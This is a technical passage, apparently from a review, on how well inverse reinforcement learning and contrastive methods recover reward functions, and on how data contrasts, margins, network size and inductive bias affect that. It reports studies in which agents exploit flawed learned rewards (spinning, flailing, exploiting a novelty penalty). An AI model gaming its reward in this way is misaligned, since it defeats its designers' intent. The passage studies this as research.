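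A single feature can make contrasts too easy. Suppose the expert opens 99.9% of its responses with a stock phrase that the baseline uses 0.1% of the time, and the expert is correct 60% of the time while the baseline is correct 40% of the time. In 99.8% of pairs, only the expert's response has the phrase. The phrase alone then identifies the expert's response with odds of about a million to one, so these pairs contribute almost nothing to the estimated weight on correctness. Only the 0.2% of pairs that match on the phrase are useful, so 50,000 pairs provide about as much information about that weight as 100 matched pairs.

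The researcher can avoid this by choosing pairs that match on the phrase, or by making both models continue from it. Matching doesn't bias the estimate, because the softmax gives the probability that each response is the expert's given both responses, and choosing pairs by their text doesn't change that probability. A rule that depends on which model wrote which response, such as keeping only good expert responses and bad baseline ones, does bias the estimate.

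Rhodes and colleagues propose a more general remedy. They create intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between the two ends, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and add the logs:

log(p₀/p₃) = log(p₀/p₁) + log(p₁/p₂) + log(p₂/p₃)

Each step is hard enough to be informative. On the Gaussian test, this method did better with 100 samples than the single classifier did with 100,000. The identity holds for any chain of distributions, so a developer could use checkpoints saved during reward training as the intermediate policies. An outside auditor with only the two finished models would have to construct intermediate policies another way.

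*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier is trained on its own neighbouring distributions but is then used to score samples from the two ends of the chain. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch, found no harm from it in their experiments, and called for more analysis. The 2023 paper proposes a multinomial classifier to avoid the mismatch.

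### Adding toxic and non-toxic examples

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, varied the mix of examples in a small language task. They fine-tuned a model with 70 million parameters on 500 short sentences that each described someone with an adjective. Half the adjectives were toxic. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model prefer non-toxic adjectives. To recover the reward, they contrasted non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before reinforcement learning.

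The recovered reward improved when Joselowitz and colleagues added toxic examples to a fixed set of non-toxic ones. Precision, the share of sentences classified as non-toxic that were non-toxic, rose from 0.64 with no toxic examples to a peak of 0.74, and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, rose steadily. Both measures fell when they added non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones. They suggest that a few informative negative examples may be more useful than many similar positive ones, and that extra non-toxic examples may be redundant or ambiguous.

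Redundancy explains why extra examples wouldn't help, but not why they would do harm. Correctly labelled examples can't enlarge the set of rewards that fit, so if the labels were sound, the harm came from how the method used the examples. The loss may be responsible, because it is −x when the reward orders a pair correctly by a gap of x. Its gradient with respect to the gap is therefore the same for every correctly ordered pair, whereas a logistic loss has almost no gradient once a pair is well separated. As a result, many similar non-toxic examples could pull the reward towards whatever they have in common.

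In the main experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues used language models of 70 and 410 million parameters. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 82.4%, compared with 88.5% and 86.2% for the larger model. This doesn't show that a larger reward network recovers more. The reward was a linear layer on the language model's own frozen features, so changing the model size changed both the expert and the features. The required margin between toxic and non-toxic sentences also rose from 5 to 10.

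On a standard set of prompts, reward training reduced the smaller expert model's rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, but the larger model's only from 23.7% to 22.2%. Yet the larger model yielded the more accurate reward, which would be surprising if the information came from the change in behaviour. The training examples were 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences from a labelled collection of comments, used in place of perfect demonstrations, so the accuracy mostly measures how well each model's features separate toxic text from non-toxic text.

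Joselowitz and colleagues also examined whether different rewards fit equally well. They saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the training procedure. Eight of these rewards had F1 scores above 0.80 but very different score distributions. Some gave toxic sentences strongly negative scores, while others gave non-toxic sentences strongly positive ones. Adding a constant to every score can turn the first pattern into the second without changing how any two sentences compare. Measuring how much real ambiguity remained would require removing differences in shift and scale first.

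### Weighting the pairs that the network gets wrong

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) kept the same pairs but changed how much each one counted. For each language model, they generated 20,000 pairs by having a baseline and a version trained against toxicity complete the same prompts. A pair was a "failure" if the current reward network put it in the wrong order or scored the two responses almost equally. Their method adds a second component to the reward, trains it only on the failures, and requires a wider margin or a sharper preference on them. One version of the method finds failures from the network's own scores, and another uses toxicity labels to find responses whose reward has the wrong sign.

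Patel and colleagues measured recovery with a simple form of the STARC distance. It subtracts each reward's mean, divides by the sum of absolute values, and adds up the absolute differences between the two results, so it runs from 0 to 2 and lower is better. (An appendix defines it instead as a squared error after the best shift and rescaling.) These are the results for the 410-million-parameter model:

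| Method | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum margin, failures from own scores | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

Using labels to identify failures improved recovery and barely changed F1, whereas having the network identify failures itself improved classification but worsened recovery under both base methods. The largest reduction in STARC distance in the table is 11%, from a version with labels, although the paper's text reports the lowest distance for the self-supervised version, with a reduction of up to 24%. The rise from 0.686 to 0.850 is 24%, so the authors may have mistaken an increase for a reduction.

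Classification can improve while recovery worsens because a classifier needs only to put responses on the right side of a threshold. Take four responses, of which the first two are toxic:

| | Scores | Correct with the best threshold | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 4, 5, 9 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Recovered reward I | 0, 5, 4, 9 | 3 of 4 | 0.2 |
| Recovered reward II | 0, 0, 9, 9 | 4 of 4 | 0.8 |

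Reward I ranks two nearly equal responses in the wrong order, which has little effect on an agent trained on it. Reward II classifies every response correctly but scores a borderline response as low as the worst one. Requiring a wide gap between the scores of near-tied responses pushes the recovered reward towards Reward II's error.

A reward like this can still be useful. When Patel and colleagues used each reward to retrain a 360-million-parameter model, its rate of toxic output fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward. A reward that can tell toxic text from non-toxic text may therefore be enough for making a model less toxic, but not for learning how the original reward traded one thing against another.

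### Does a tighter margin add information?

Patel and colleagues prove that requiring a wider margin on failures shrinks the feasible reward set, and conclude that this makes the reward less ambiguous. Their proof covers rewards that are weighted sums of features. Ordinary pairs must have a reward gap of at least M, and failures must have a gap of at least M′, where M′ is larger than M. Any weights that satisfy the wider margin also satisfy the narrower one, so the feasible set does shrink.

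Raising the required margin from M to M′ shrinks the set of feasible rewards, but every reward it removes is a rescaled copy of one that remains. If some weights give every pair a gap of at least M, multiplying them all by M′/M makes every gap at least M′ and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The larger margin therefore excludes no ranking. The STARC distance, the measure that Patel and colleagues chose, also ignores scale, so the smaller set is no less ambiguous by that measure.

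If the weights are bounded, requiring a larger margin can exclude rankings, but it may exclude the right one. Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0.1, and no weight may exceed 1. In a failure where the responses differ only by one unit of the second feature, their true rewards differ by 0.1. Requiring a gap of at least 0.5 would therefore exclude the true reward.

The maximum-entropy version of the proof has a similar weakness. It defines a set of weights whose total loss is below a fixed threshold, then shrinks that set by counting failures more heavily, which can only raise the loss. Duplicating every pair in the dataset would also shrink the set, because it would double the loss, but it would add no information.

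A noisy expert makes the extra weight actively misleading. When the expert and the baseline give different responses to the two-response prompt, the expert's response is the worse one 27% of the time. These pairs are genuine evidence, because their frequency shows how large the reward gap is. A reward network that has learned the right order will nevertheless count them as failures. If they carry w times the normal weight, the fitted gap, in units of β, is

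log(0.73 / (0.27w)) = 1 − log w

The true gap is 1. With w = 2, the fitted gap falls to 0.31, and with w = 2.7 it disappears. Patel and colleagues reduced the extra weight during training and put the corrections in a separate component, so the distortion in their experiments was probably smaller.

The network may score two responses almost equally because it has not learned which is better, in which case more data would help, or because they are about equally good, in which case the tie is correct. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may misclassify ambiguity as error. The version with labels works better because the labels supply information that the pairs lack.

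Their clearest evidence about contrasts comes from a smaller experiment that kept the total number of pairs fixed and changed only the kind. In some pairs, the baseline's response was toxic and the expert's was not. In most of the others, neither was toxic. The STARC distance fell as the share of the first kind rose. When such pairs were scarce, every method did badly, and the failure-aware method did no better than the standard ones and sometimes slightly worse. Reweighting can't supply contrasts that are missing from the data. The distances were measured on the training data, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Still, the experiment varies the kind of contrast separately from the amount, which the tests of pair count and K in IR³ didn't do.

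### Demonstrators who fail in different places

Adding demonstrators can also provide more kinds of contrast, even if every demonstrator is bad at the task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a bound ε on how much reward each demonstrator loses relative to the best policy. Each bound excludes every reward under which that demonstrator would lose more than ε. The feasible reward set contains the rewards that satisfy all the bounds, so another demonstrator can only narrow the set or leave it unchanged.

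Kim and colleagues give a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to narrow it:

ε < α / n

Here n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of its time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. Rewards are scaled to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. We can see why the condition works from a reward that assigns 1/n to each pair the earlier demonstrators visited, including their mistakes, and 0 to every other pair.

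1. The earlier demonstrators always collect 1/n, the most that anyone can get under this reward, so their bounds can't exclude it.
2. The new demonstrator collects nothing for a share α of its time, so it loses α/n.
3. If its bound is below α/n, this reward is no longer feasible.

If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, the condition requires the new one's bound to be below 0.002, a fifth of what a policy could collect under this reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it guarantees only that some reward is ruled out, which may have been implausible anyway.

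Another theorem guarantees recovery without any near-optimal demonstrator. It requires that, for every wrong reward under which π*, the best policy under the true reward, would lose more than δ, there is a demonstrator and a reward R that satisfy two conditions. First, π* is optimal under R, and the demonstrator's loss under R is within δ of its bound. Second, π* outperforms the demonstrator by more under the wrong reward than under R.

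1. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's loss equals the best policy's loss plus the best policy's lead over the demonstrator.
2. The best policy's loss is more than δ.
3. The lead is more than ε − δ, because it was at least that under the other reward and has grown.
4. The total is more than ε, so the demonstrator's bound excludes the wrong reward.

The best policy under any surviving reward therefore loses at most δ. This result depends on the bounds as well as on coverage. A bound that is too loose excludes few rewards, and one that is too tight may exclude the true reward, as an arbitrary margin can. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning them.

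One experiment tested the effect of demonstrator variety in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the true best policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With the same demonstrations, a maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour and 19 of the 20 demonstrators do the wrong thing at any portal. Each demonstrator also added 100 trajectories, so the amount of data grew along with its variety. The maximum-entropy result shows that the extra data was not enough by itself, and that variety helps only if the method can use it.

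A test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, gave a similar but weaker result. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls in place of the others. Kim and colleagues found that the learned model scored a perfect response above one with at most a single error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

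An older approach uses a ranking instead of bounds. T-REX, introduced by Brown, Goo and colleagues in 2019, learns a reward that reproduces the order of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If a robot walks 1, 2 and 3 metres in three ranked attempts, a reward that increases with distance fits the ranking, and a policy trained on it may walk 10 metres. A reward that peaks at 3 metres and then falls fits equally well, so the extrapolation depends on which reward the network learns. Kim and colleagues object that the theory behind such methods guarantees better performance rather than recovery of the reward. Demonstrators who are equally good at different tasks, like those in the portal experiment, also can't be strictly ranked.

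Demonstrators can differ in how far ahead they plan as well as in skill. An earlier result showed that two experts with different known discounts can determine a shared reward up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the discounts are unknown. The set of feasible rewards then grows, because a change in the assumed discount can compensate for a change in the reward. If the observer assumes the wrong discounts, either no reward reproduces the experts' noisy policies, or exactly one does (up to a constant) and it may be false. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discounts allowed any reward to fit. Adding experts can therefore reveal that the assumed discounts are wrong, as well as narrow the set of feasible rewards.

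For a language model whose whole response counts as one action, a second expert trained on the same reward with a different penalty strength β adds little in theory, because its log ratio to the baseline is the same reward on a different scale. It can still help in practice, since a weaker penalty magnifies small reward gaps and a stronger one keeps the policies close enough to measure large gaps. A different baseline can reveal more. If neither original model ever writes poems, a new baseline that does, together with an expert trained from it on the same reward, gives the first evidence of how the reward scores poems.

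### Choosing the next contrast

An experimenter who can change the situation doesn't have to wait for a useful demonstrator. Suppose the driver from the earlier example always takes the better route. The lane is worth 7.6 to her and the motorway 9. The observer knows the lane's value, but knows only that the motorway is worth at most 18. When she takes the motorway, the observer can infer only that it is worth between 0 and 10.4 more than the lane. Watching her make the same choice on more mornings won't narrow that range.

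The observer can then measure the lead by adding a motorway toll whose cost to the driver is known. She takes the lane when the toll is 5.2 or 2.6 and returns to the motorway when it is 1.3, so the lead is between 1.3 and 2.6. Setting each toll in the middle of the remaining range halves that range, so seven tolls locate the lead to within about 0.08. This works because the rewards still consistent with her earlier choices would lead to different choices at the next toll.

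An observer can also choose where to collect data within a fixed environment, which Lindner, Krause and Ramponi studied in 2022 as active exploration. The bounds of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain from doing so can be large when the existing data are badly distributed.

With a language model, an auditor can choose the prompts, for example by training several reward networks on the same pairs and looking for prompts where they rank the responses differently. In the logistic example, rewards for correctness alone and for length alone disagree only on the rare pairs. The auditor would therefore look for prompts to which the models give both short correct answers and long wrong ones. Disagreement between networks is a better guide than a near-tie within one network, because all the networks may score two responses as equally good. Networks can also agree because they share the same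 flaw, so it is worth including some prompts chosen without using the networks.

The auditor can't use just any prompt, because the log-ratio identity assumes that training brought the expert to its optimum. On prompts unlike any in its reward training, the expert's behaviour may reflect how the model happened to generalise rather than what the reward would have favoured. A prompt that separates two candidate rewards is therefore useful only if the expert's training included similar prompts.

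## What does a larger network do where the data leave the reward open?

Even well-chosen contrasts leave part of the reward undetermined, but training still ends with one network that scores every response. When several rewards fit the data equally well, the one that training produces depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and any penalty added to the loss. Researchers call the tendency to favour some of these rewards over others inductive bias. Enlarging a network can change its inductive bias as well as the range of rewards it can represent.

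### Two networks that fit equally well

Without the rare comparisons in the earlier logistic example, any weights on correctness and length that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. The true weights are 1 for correctness and 0 for length.

Suppose two networks learn from these pairs by gradient descent with small steps. The first uses one parameter as the weight on each feature. The second multiplies two parameters to produce each weight, so it has four parameters but can represent the same rewards. Both networks start with a weight of 0.01 on correctness and 0.0025 on length. In the second network, the two parameters behind each weight start equal.

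1. Correctness and length differ by the same amount in every pair, so each step adds the same amount to both weights of the first network. The weights keep their starting difference of 0.0075 and end at about 0.504 and 0.496.
2. In the second network, a step changes each weight in proportion to its current size. The weights keep their starting ratio of 4 to 1 and end at 0.8 and 0.2.

The two networks have identical training losses, but they rank an unseen pair in opposite orders when the wrong response is two units longer than the correct one. The first network scores the correct response 0.49 lower than the wrong one (0.504 − 2 × 0.496), and the second scores it 0.40 higher (0.8 − 2 × 0.2).

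Initialisation alone can have the same effect. If the first network starts at 0.4 and −0.2, it keeps that difference of 0.6 and also ends at 0.8 and 0.2. Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss to discourage some solutions, can do this too. A very weak penalty on the sum of the squared weights leads to 0.5 and 0.5, while one that counts the square of the length weight four times leads to 0.8 and 0.2. If the true reward weighted correctness and length equally, the first network would have ranked the unseen pair correctly. We could not tell which network was right from more pairs of the same kind.

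### A restriction that recovers the reward

A researcher can also deliberately narrow the choice by allowing only certain rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with experts that obey safety limits, which add their own ambiguity. In one of their examples, an expert chooses between actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and a rule caps the second action at 75% of choices. The cap lowers the expert's use of that action from 88% to 75%, the same rate it would produce for any reward gap above log 3 (about 1.10).

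The experiment used a grid of 36 cells with a reward of 0.5 in each of two boundary cells and zero elsewhere. The expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. The observer knew the expert's behaviour exactly, so there was no sampling error. One class of rewards had a separate weight for each of the 20 boundary cells and was zero in the interior, while the other had a separate weight for each of the 36 cells.

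Only the boundary class meets a rank condition that guarantees exact recovery. The condition requires that no nonzero reward in the class be a combination of potential shaping and bonuses or penalties on the capped areas. The 36-cell class doesn't meet it because the class allows the same bonus on every cell of a capped rectangle. If the expert already spends all its permitted time in that rectangle, the bonus doesn't change its behaviour.

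The table gives the loss of a policy trained on each recovered reward, measured by the expert's objective. In the last two rows, the observer ignored the caps while inferring the reward.

| Reward class | Caps during inference | Loss with the caps in force | Loss after lifting the caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 boundary cells | Known | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| All 36 cells | Known | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 20 boundary cells | Ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
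| All 36 cells | Ignored | 0.01 | 0.59 |

When the observer knew about the caps, the boundary class recovered the reward almost perfectly, while the 36-cell class recovered it with a slight error. Both explained the expert's behaviour, so the difference came from restricting the reward class. The resulting loss is tiny, so the experiment illustrates the principle better than it shows a practical benefit.

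An observer who ignores the caps can explain why the expert stays out of the rectangles only by putting a penalty in the reward. The boundary class can't penalise interior cells, so it fits badly. The 36-cell class fits ten times better but loses twice as much once the caps are gone, presumably because its reward still penalises areas that the expert would now enter. The boundary class's poor fit was at least a sign that an assumption was wrong, but the 36-cell class hid the error by fitting penalties to the interior cells.

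The form of a restriction matters as well as the number of weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also learned from samples of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, using all 36 cells but limiting the overall size of the weights. Limiting the sum of their absolute values gave rewards much closer to the truth than limiting the sum of their squares. They attribute this to the first limit tending to set most weights to zero, which suits a reward that is zero in 34 of 36 cells. Both limits exactly matched the size of the true reward, which an observer would not normally know.

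Restricting the reward class can therefore supply information that the data lack, provided the class contains the true reward. If one of the rewarded cells had been in the interior, the boundary class could not have represented the reward.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Neural networks have no such explicit list of permitted rewards, so their bias is harder to inspect. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when that bias favours the wrong reward. They call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has low error on test data but produces a poor policy when an agent optimises it.

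Their evidence comes from preferences rather than demonstrations. For each simulated robot task, they generated 324 trajectories by mixing an expert's actions with different amounts of randomness. They then used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They fit a reward network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to these labels, then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

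| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward | What the robot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Fold the arm and spin |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Move the spoon towards and behind the head |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Flail near the itch |

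The learned rewards scored these policies above policies trained on the true reward, so the rewards were at fault, not the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute distance. The two measures are nearly the same in front of the face, but as the spoon moves behind the head, the signed difference becomes more negative and the learned reward keeps rising.

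Distractor features caused the spinning in Reacher. The network's inputs included joint angles and velocities, which have no effect on the true reward. In the training data, high velocity correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network learned a small positive weight for velocity. That weight had little effect on the score for ordinary movements, but a spinning arm moves so fast that velocity dominated the score. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors one by one, performance improved almost linearly. Accuracy on test pairs also rose slightly, which suggests that the comparisons contained some evidence against the distractors, but too little to overcome the network's bias.

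Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the signed difference is computed from positions that the true reward uses. In the scratching task, neither more comparisons nor a larger network produced a policy that could scratch. Adding an input that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred raised performance sharply. The network could already have computed this from its other inputs, since a scratch requires contact at a new point with limited force. The new input therefore made the right reward easier to find without adding information or enlarging the network.

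Adding more comparisons of the same kind helped with feeding far more than with scratching. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, while success at scratching never passed 2%.

### What changing the network's size did

Tien and colleagues tuned networks of several sizes at each amount of data. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. On Reacher, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network, and with 780 comparisons larger networks tended to do worse.

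They also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, once on the states used for reward learning and once on those the agent reached during policy training. The table gives each distance and the correlation it implies.

| Hidden layers | Distance on reward-learning states | Correlation | Distance on policy-training states | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, 64 | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
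| 256, 256, 256 | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |

The larger network came closer to the true reward on familiar states, but its correlation with the true reward vanished on the states that mattered for the policy. Measuring fidelity only on familiar states would have shown a modest benefit from size. This is one comparison between two networks, so it does not establish that larger networks generally extrapolate worse.

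Slightly noisy labels had a similar effect. When a simulated judge made errors on about 3% of comparisons, the learned reward was closer to the true reward on the reward-learning states than one learned from perfect labels, but further from it on the policy-training states. Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the agent near the training data by adding a penalty from a second network trained to recognise unfamiliar states. The agent learned to exploit the penalty too, and performance got worse.

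A larger network can also help. In the later study by Dou and colleagues, two reward models were about equally accurate, but some policies trained better with the larger one.

### Bounds that grow with the reward class

Learning theory gives a general reason to be cautious about large reward classes. Most relevant results concern adversarial imitation, in which a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from those of the current policy. The discriminator's output serves as the policy's reward, and the two train in alternation until the discriminator can no longer tell the expert's pairs from the policy's.

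Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, measure the distance between expert and policy by the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in the class can produce. With m samples from each, and discriminator scores between −Δ and Δ, this distance is at most the sum of four parts, with probability 1 − δ:

- the smallest distance on the samples that any available policy could achieve
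- 2(C_E + C_π), where C_E and C_π measure the complexity of the discriminator class on the expert's samples and the policy's samples
- 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m), an allowance for sampling error
- the amount by which training fell short of the best policy

The complexity here is Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, one assigns a random sign, +1 or −1, to each sample, finds the discriminator whose scores best match the signs, and averages its match over many random assignments. If a network can match every assignment with scores of Δ and −Δ, both C_E and C_π equal Δ, and the second part of the bound alone is 4Δ. The distance cannot exceed 2Δ, so the bound adds no information for such a network.

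A small class of discriminators makes the bound tighter but can make the distance meaningless. If the only discriminator gives every state and action a score of zero, the distance is zero for every policy, however bad. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that a richer class is still needed to ensure that the policy performs well. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) had described the same trade-off for generative adversarial networks, the image-generating systems on which adversarial imitation was modeled. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) applies Rademacher complexity to the reward class itself, and divides each trajectory into blocks to handle the dependence between successive steps.

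Such bounds don't always grow quickly with the number of parameters. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a number of trajectories proportional to log(2d/δ)/ε² is enough for a loss of at most ε. With δ = 0.05, going from 36 features to a million multiplies that number by only 2.4. The limit on the weights keeps the class of rewards simple even when it has many parameters.

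All these results bound how closely a policy imitates the expert or how much reward it loses in the expert's environment. Like Zhang and colleagues' theorem, they don't bound the error in the recovered reward.

### Small discriminators in adversarial imitation

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested design choices on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten pairings of a simulated robot task with a source of demonstrations, varying dozens of settings at random. Each pairing had 11 demonstrations, and the agents usually saw only every twentieth step of each one.

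Discriminators with a single hidden layer gave the best results on all the tasks. The width of that layer mattered little unless it was very small. With human demonstrations, however, narrower networks did significantly better. Orsini and colleagues suggest that human demonstrations have quirks that a discriminator can easily overfit. They warn against drawing general conclusions from the human data, which only two of the ten combinations used.

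Explicit regularisation helped on harder tasks, such as controlling a simulated humanoid or a five-fingered hand, but discriminators did very well without it on the four easiest tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, worked best overall. Standard methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, were nearly as good. Discriminators with no explicit regulariser did best with a learning rate at least a hundred times lower than the agent's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow training is itself a form of regularisation.

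These scores measure how quickly and how well policies learned, so they don't show which discriminators came closest to the true reward. A small discriminator may also have helped for a reason unrelated to overfitting, since one that separates expert from policy too accurately can make the policy harder to train. A discriminator also receives new samples as the policy changes, unlike the networks in IR³ and in the experiments by Tien and colleagues, which could not correct their scores for behaviour that appeared only during policy training.

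### One backbone, two kinds of reward model

Inductive bias is hard to isolate in most of these experiments, because changing a network's size also changes what it can represent. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, came closer to isolating it by training two kinds of reward model from the same language model, with the same preference data and loss.

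An explicit reward model adds a linear layer, or head, that turns the language model's internal representation of a whole response into a score. An implicit reward model, such as the one DPO trains, uses the log-ratio reward derived earlier as its score, so it needs no separate head. Training it on the preferences changes the language model's own probabilities.

A simplified case with one-token responses and fixed internal representations shows why the two models generalise differently. Suppose every training pair labels "Yes" as better than "No", and we want to know how each model will rank "Sure" against "Never".

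1. A language model gives each possible next token a score and applies a softmax, so the log probability of a token is its score minus a term shared by all tokens.
2. The loss depends only on the difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so the shared term cancels.
3. Each training step therefore changes only the parameters that score "Yes" and "No". The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" stay tied, however long training continues.
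4. The explicit head scores internal representations. If the representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes", training that raises the reward of one also raises the reward of the other.

Razin and colleagues prove this result for gradient descent. The implicit model ranks unseen tokens correctly half the time, while the explicit model can rank them all correctly if similar meanings have similar representations. With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than guessing, because two synonyms are often both likely at the same point in a sentence, and raising the probability of one lowers the other's.

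The test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit models both reached perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models kept their perfect accuracy, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

Experiments with standard datasets and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave less extreme results. Below, "reworded" means paraphrases and translations for the chat data, and a different set of problems for the mathematics data.

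| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Each comparison held the backbone and the data coverage fixed, so neither can explain these differences. After training on chat, however, the implicit models were ten points more accurate than the explicit model on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

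They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model struggles because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit models to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to its start, a task where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy and the explicit models with 98.0%, but the implicit models never generated a correct route.

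IR³ uses an explicit reward head with several layers. DPO matched the expert's behaviour better in that paper, but the comparison tested the policy DPO produced, not DPO's accuracy as a reward model on reworded responses. DPO may still be worse at scoring unfamiliar text.

### Do large networks need restricting?

Large networks often generalise well without explicit restrictions. Razin and colleagues cite an extensive literature that tries to explain why networks with more parameters than they need tend to do well on new data, although other parameter settings would fit the training data and fail elsewhere. The usual explanation is that gradient descent reaches some of the fitting solutions far more readily than others. The results on the four easy tasks in the study by Orsini and colleagues are consistent with this, as are the gains that earlier studies found in preference models with billions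 of parameters. Complexity bounds don't contradict this explanation, because they cover even the worst reward in the class, which training may never find.

This is a good reason not to shrink a reward network merely because it has many parameters. It is less reassuring where the data leave the reward open, because a network generalises well there only if its bias agrees with a reward that the data can't confirm. The four-parameter network in the first example ranked the unseen pair correctly only because its starting weights favoured correctness. Swapping those two starting weights would have reversed its ranking without changing its training loss.

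## What else can make fidelity stop rising?

A network's inductive bias matters only where the data don't determine the reward. Even with plentiful data and a large network, fidelity can also stop rising because of how researchers score the recovered reward, train the expert or train the network. Neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind removes these limits, which would explain why both curves in IR³ stopped rising at the same fidelity.

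### Correlations that mix prompts

Suppose each true reward is the sum of a prompt part, which is the same for every response to that prompt, and a response part. The two parts are independent, with variances of 0.25 and 1. A network recovers the response part perfectly but gives every prompt the same average score. If we pool responses from many prompts:

1. The covariance between the true and recovered rewards is 1, the variance of the part they share.
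2. The true rewards have a variance of 1.25, and the recovered ones have a variance of 1.
3. The Pearson correlation is therefore 1/√1.25, or 0.894.

If both parts are normally distributed, the Spearman correlation is also about 0.89. Neither a larger network nor more pairs can raise either figure, because the contrastive loss doesn't constrain the prompt offsets. If the network gives prompts arbitrary averages, the correlation is lower still, and it falls to 0.80 when those averages also have a variance of 0.25. It could be higher if the network's averages happen to follow the true ones.

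The example matches the plateau in IR³, but that proves little, because we chose the variances. Beigi and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the responses or how much of each reward's variance lies between prompts.

Pairwise accuracy is a partial check. In the example, accuracy within a prompt would be 100%, whereas Beigi and colleagues report 87.8% for UltraRM. If the two responses in each of their pairs share a prompt, the prompt offsets can't explain those errors. For normally distributed rewards with a correlation of ρ, the share of pairs in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so 87.8% accuracy corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of about 0.93. The published Pearson correlation for UltraRM is 0.91, so in this case the offsets lower it very little. If each pair instead mixes two prompts, the offsets lower the accuracy too, and a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to 86% accuracy.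 The published figures are roughly compatible with either kind of pair.

Prompt offsets also shouldn't affect a policy trained on the recovered reward, because they don't change which response to a prompt is best. Of the five rewards in IR³, ArmoRM had both the lowest correlation and the largest loss of reward after retraining, so offsets alone can't explain why it was harder to recover.

### Experts that stop short of the optimum

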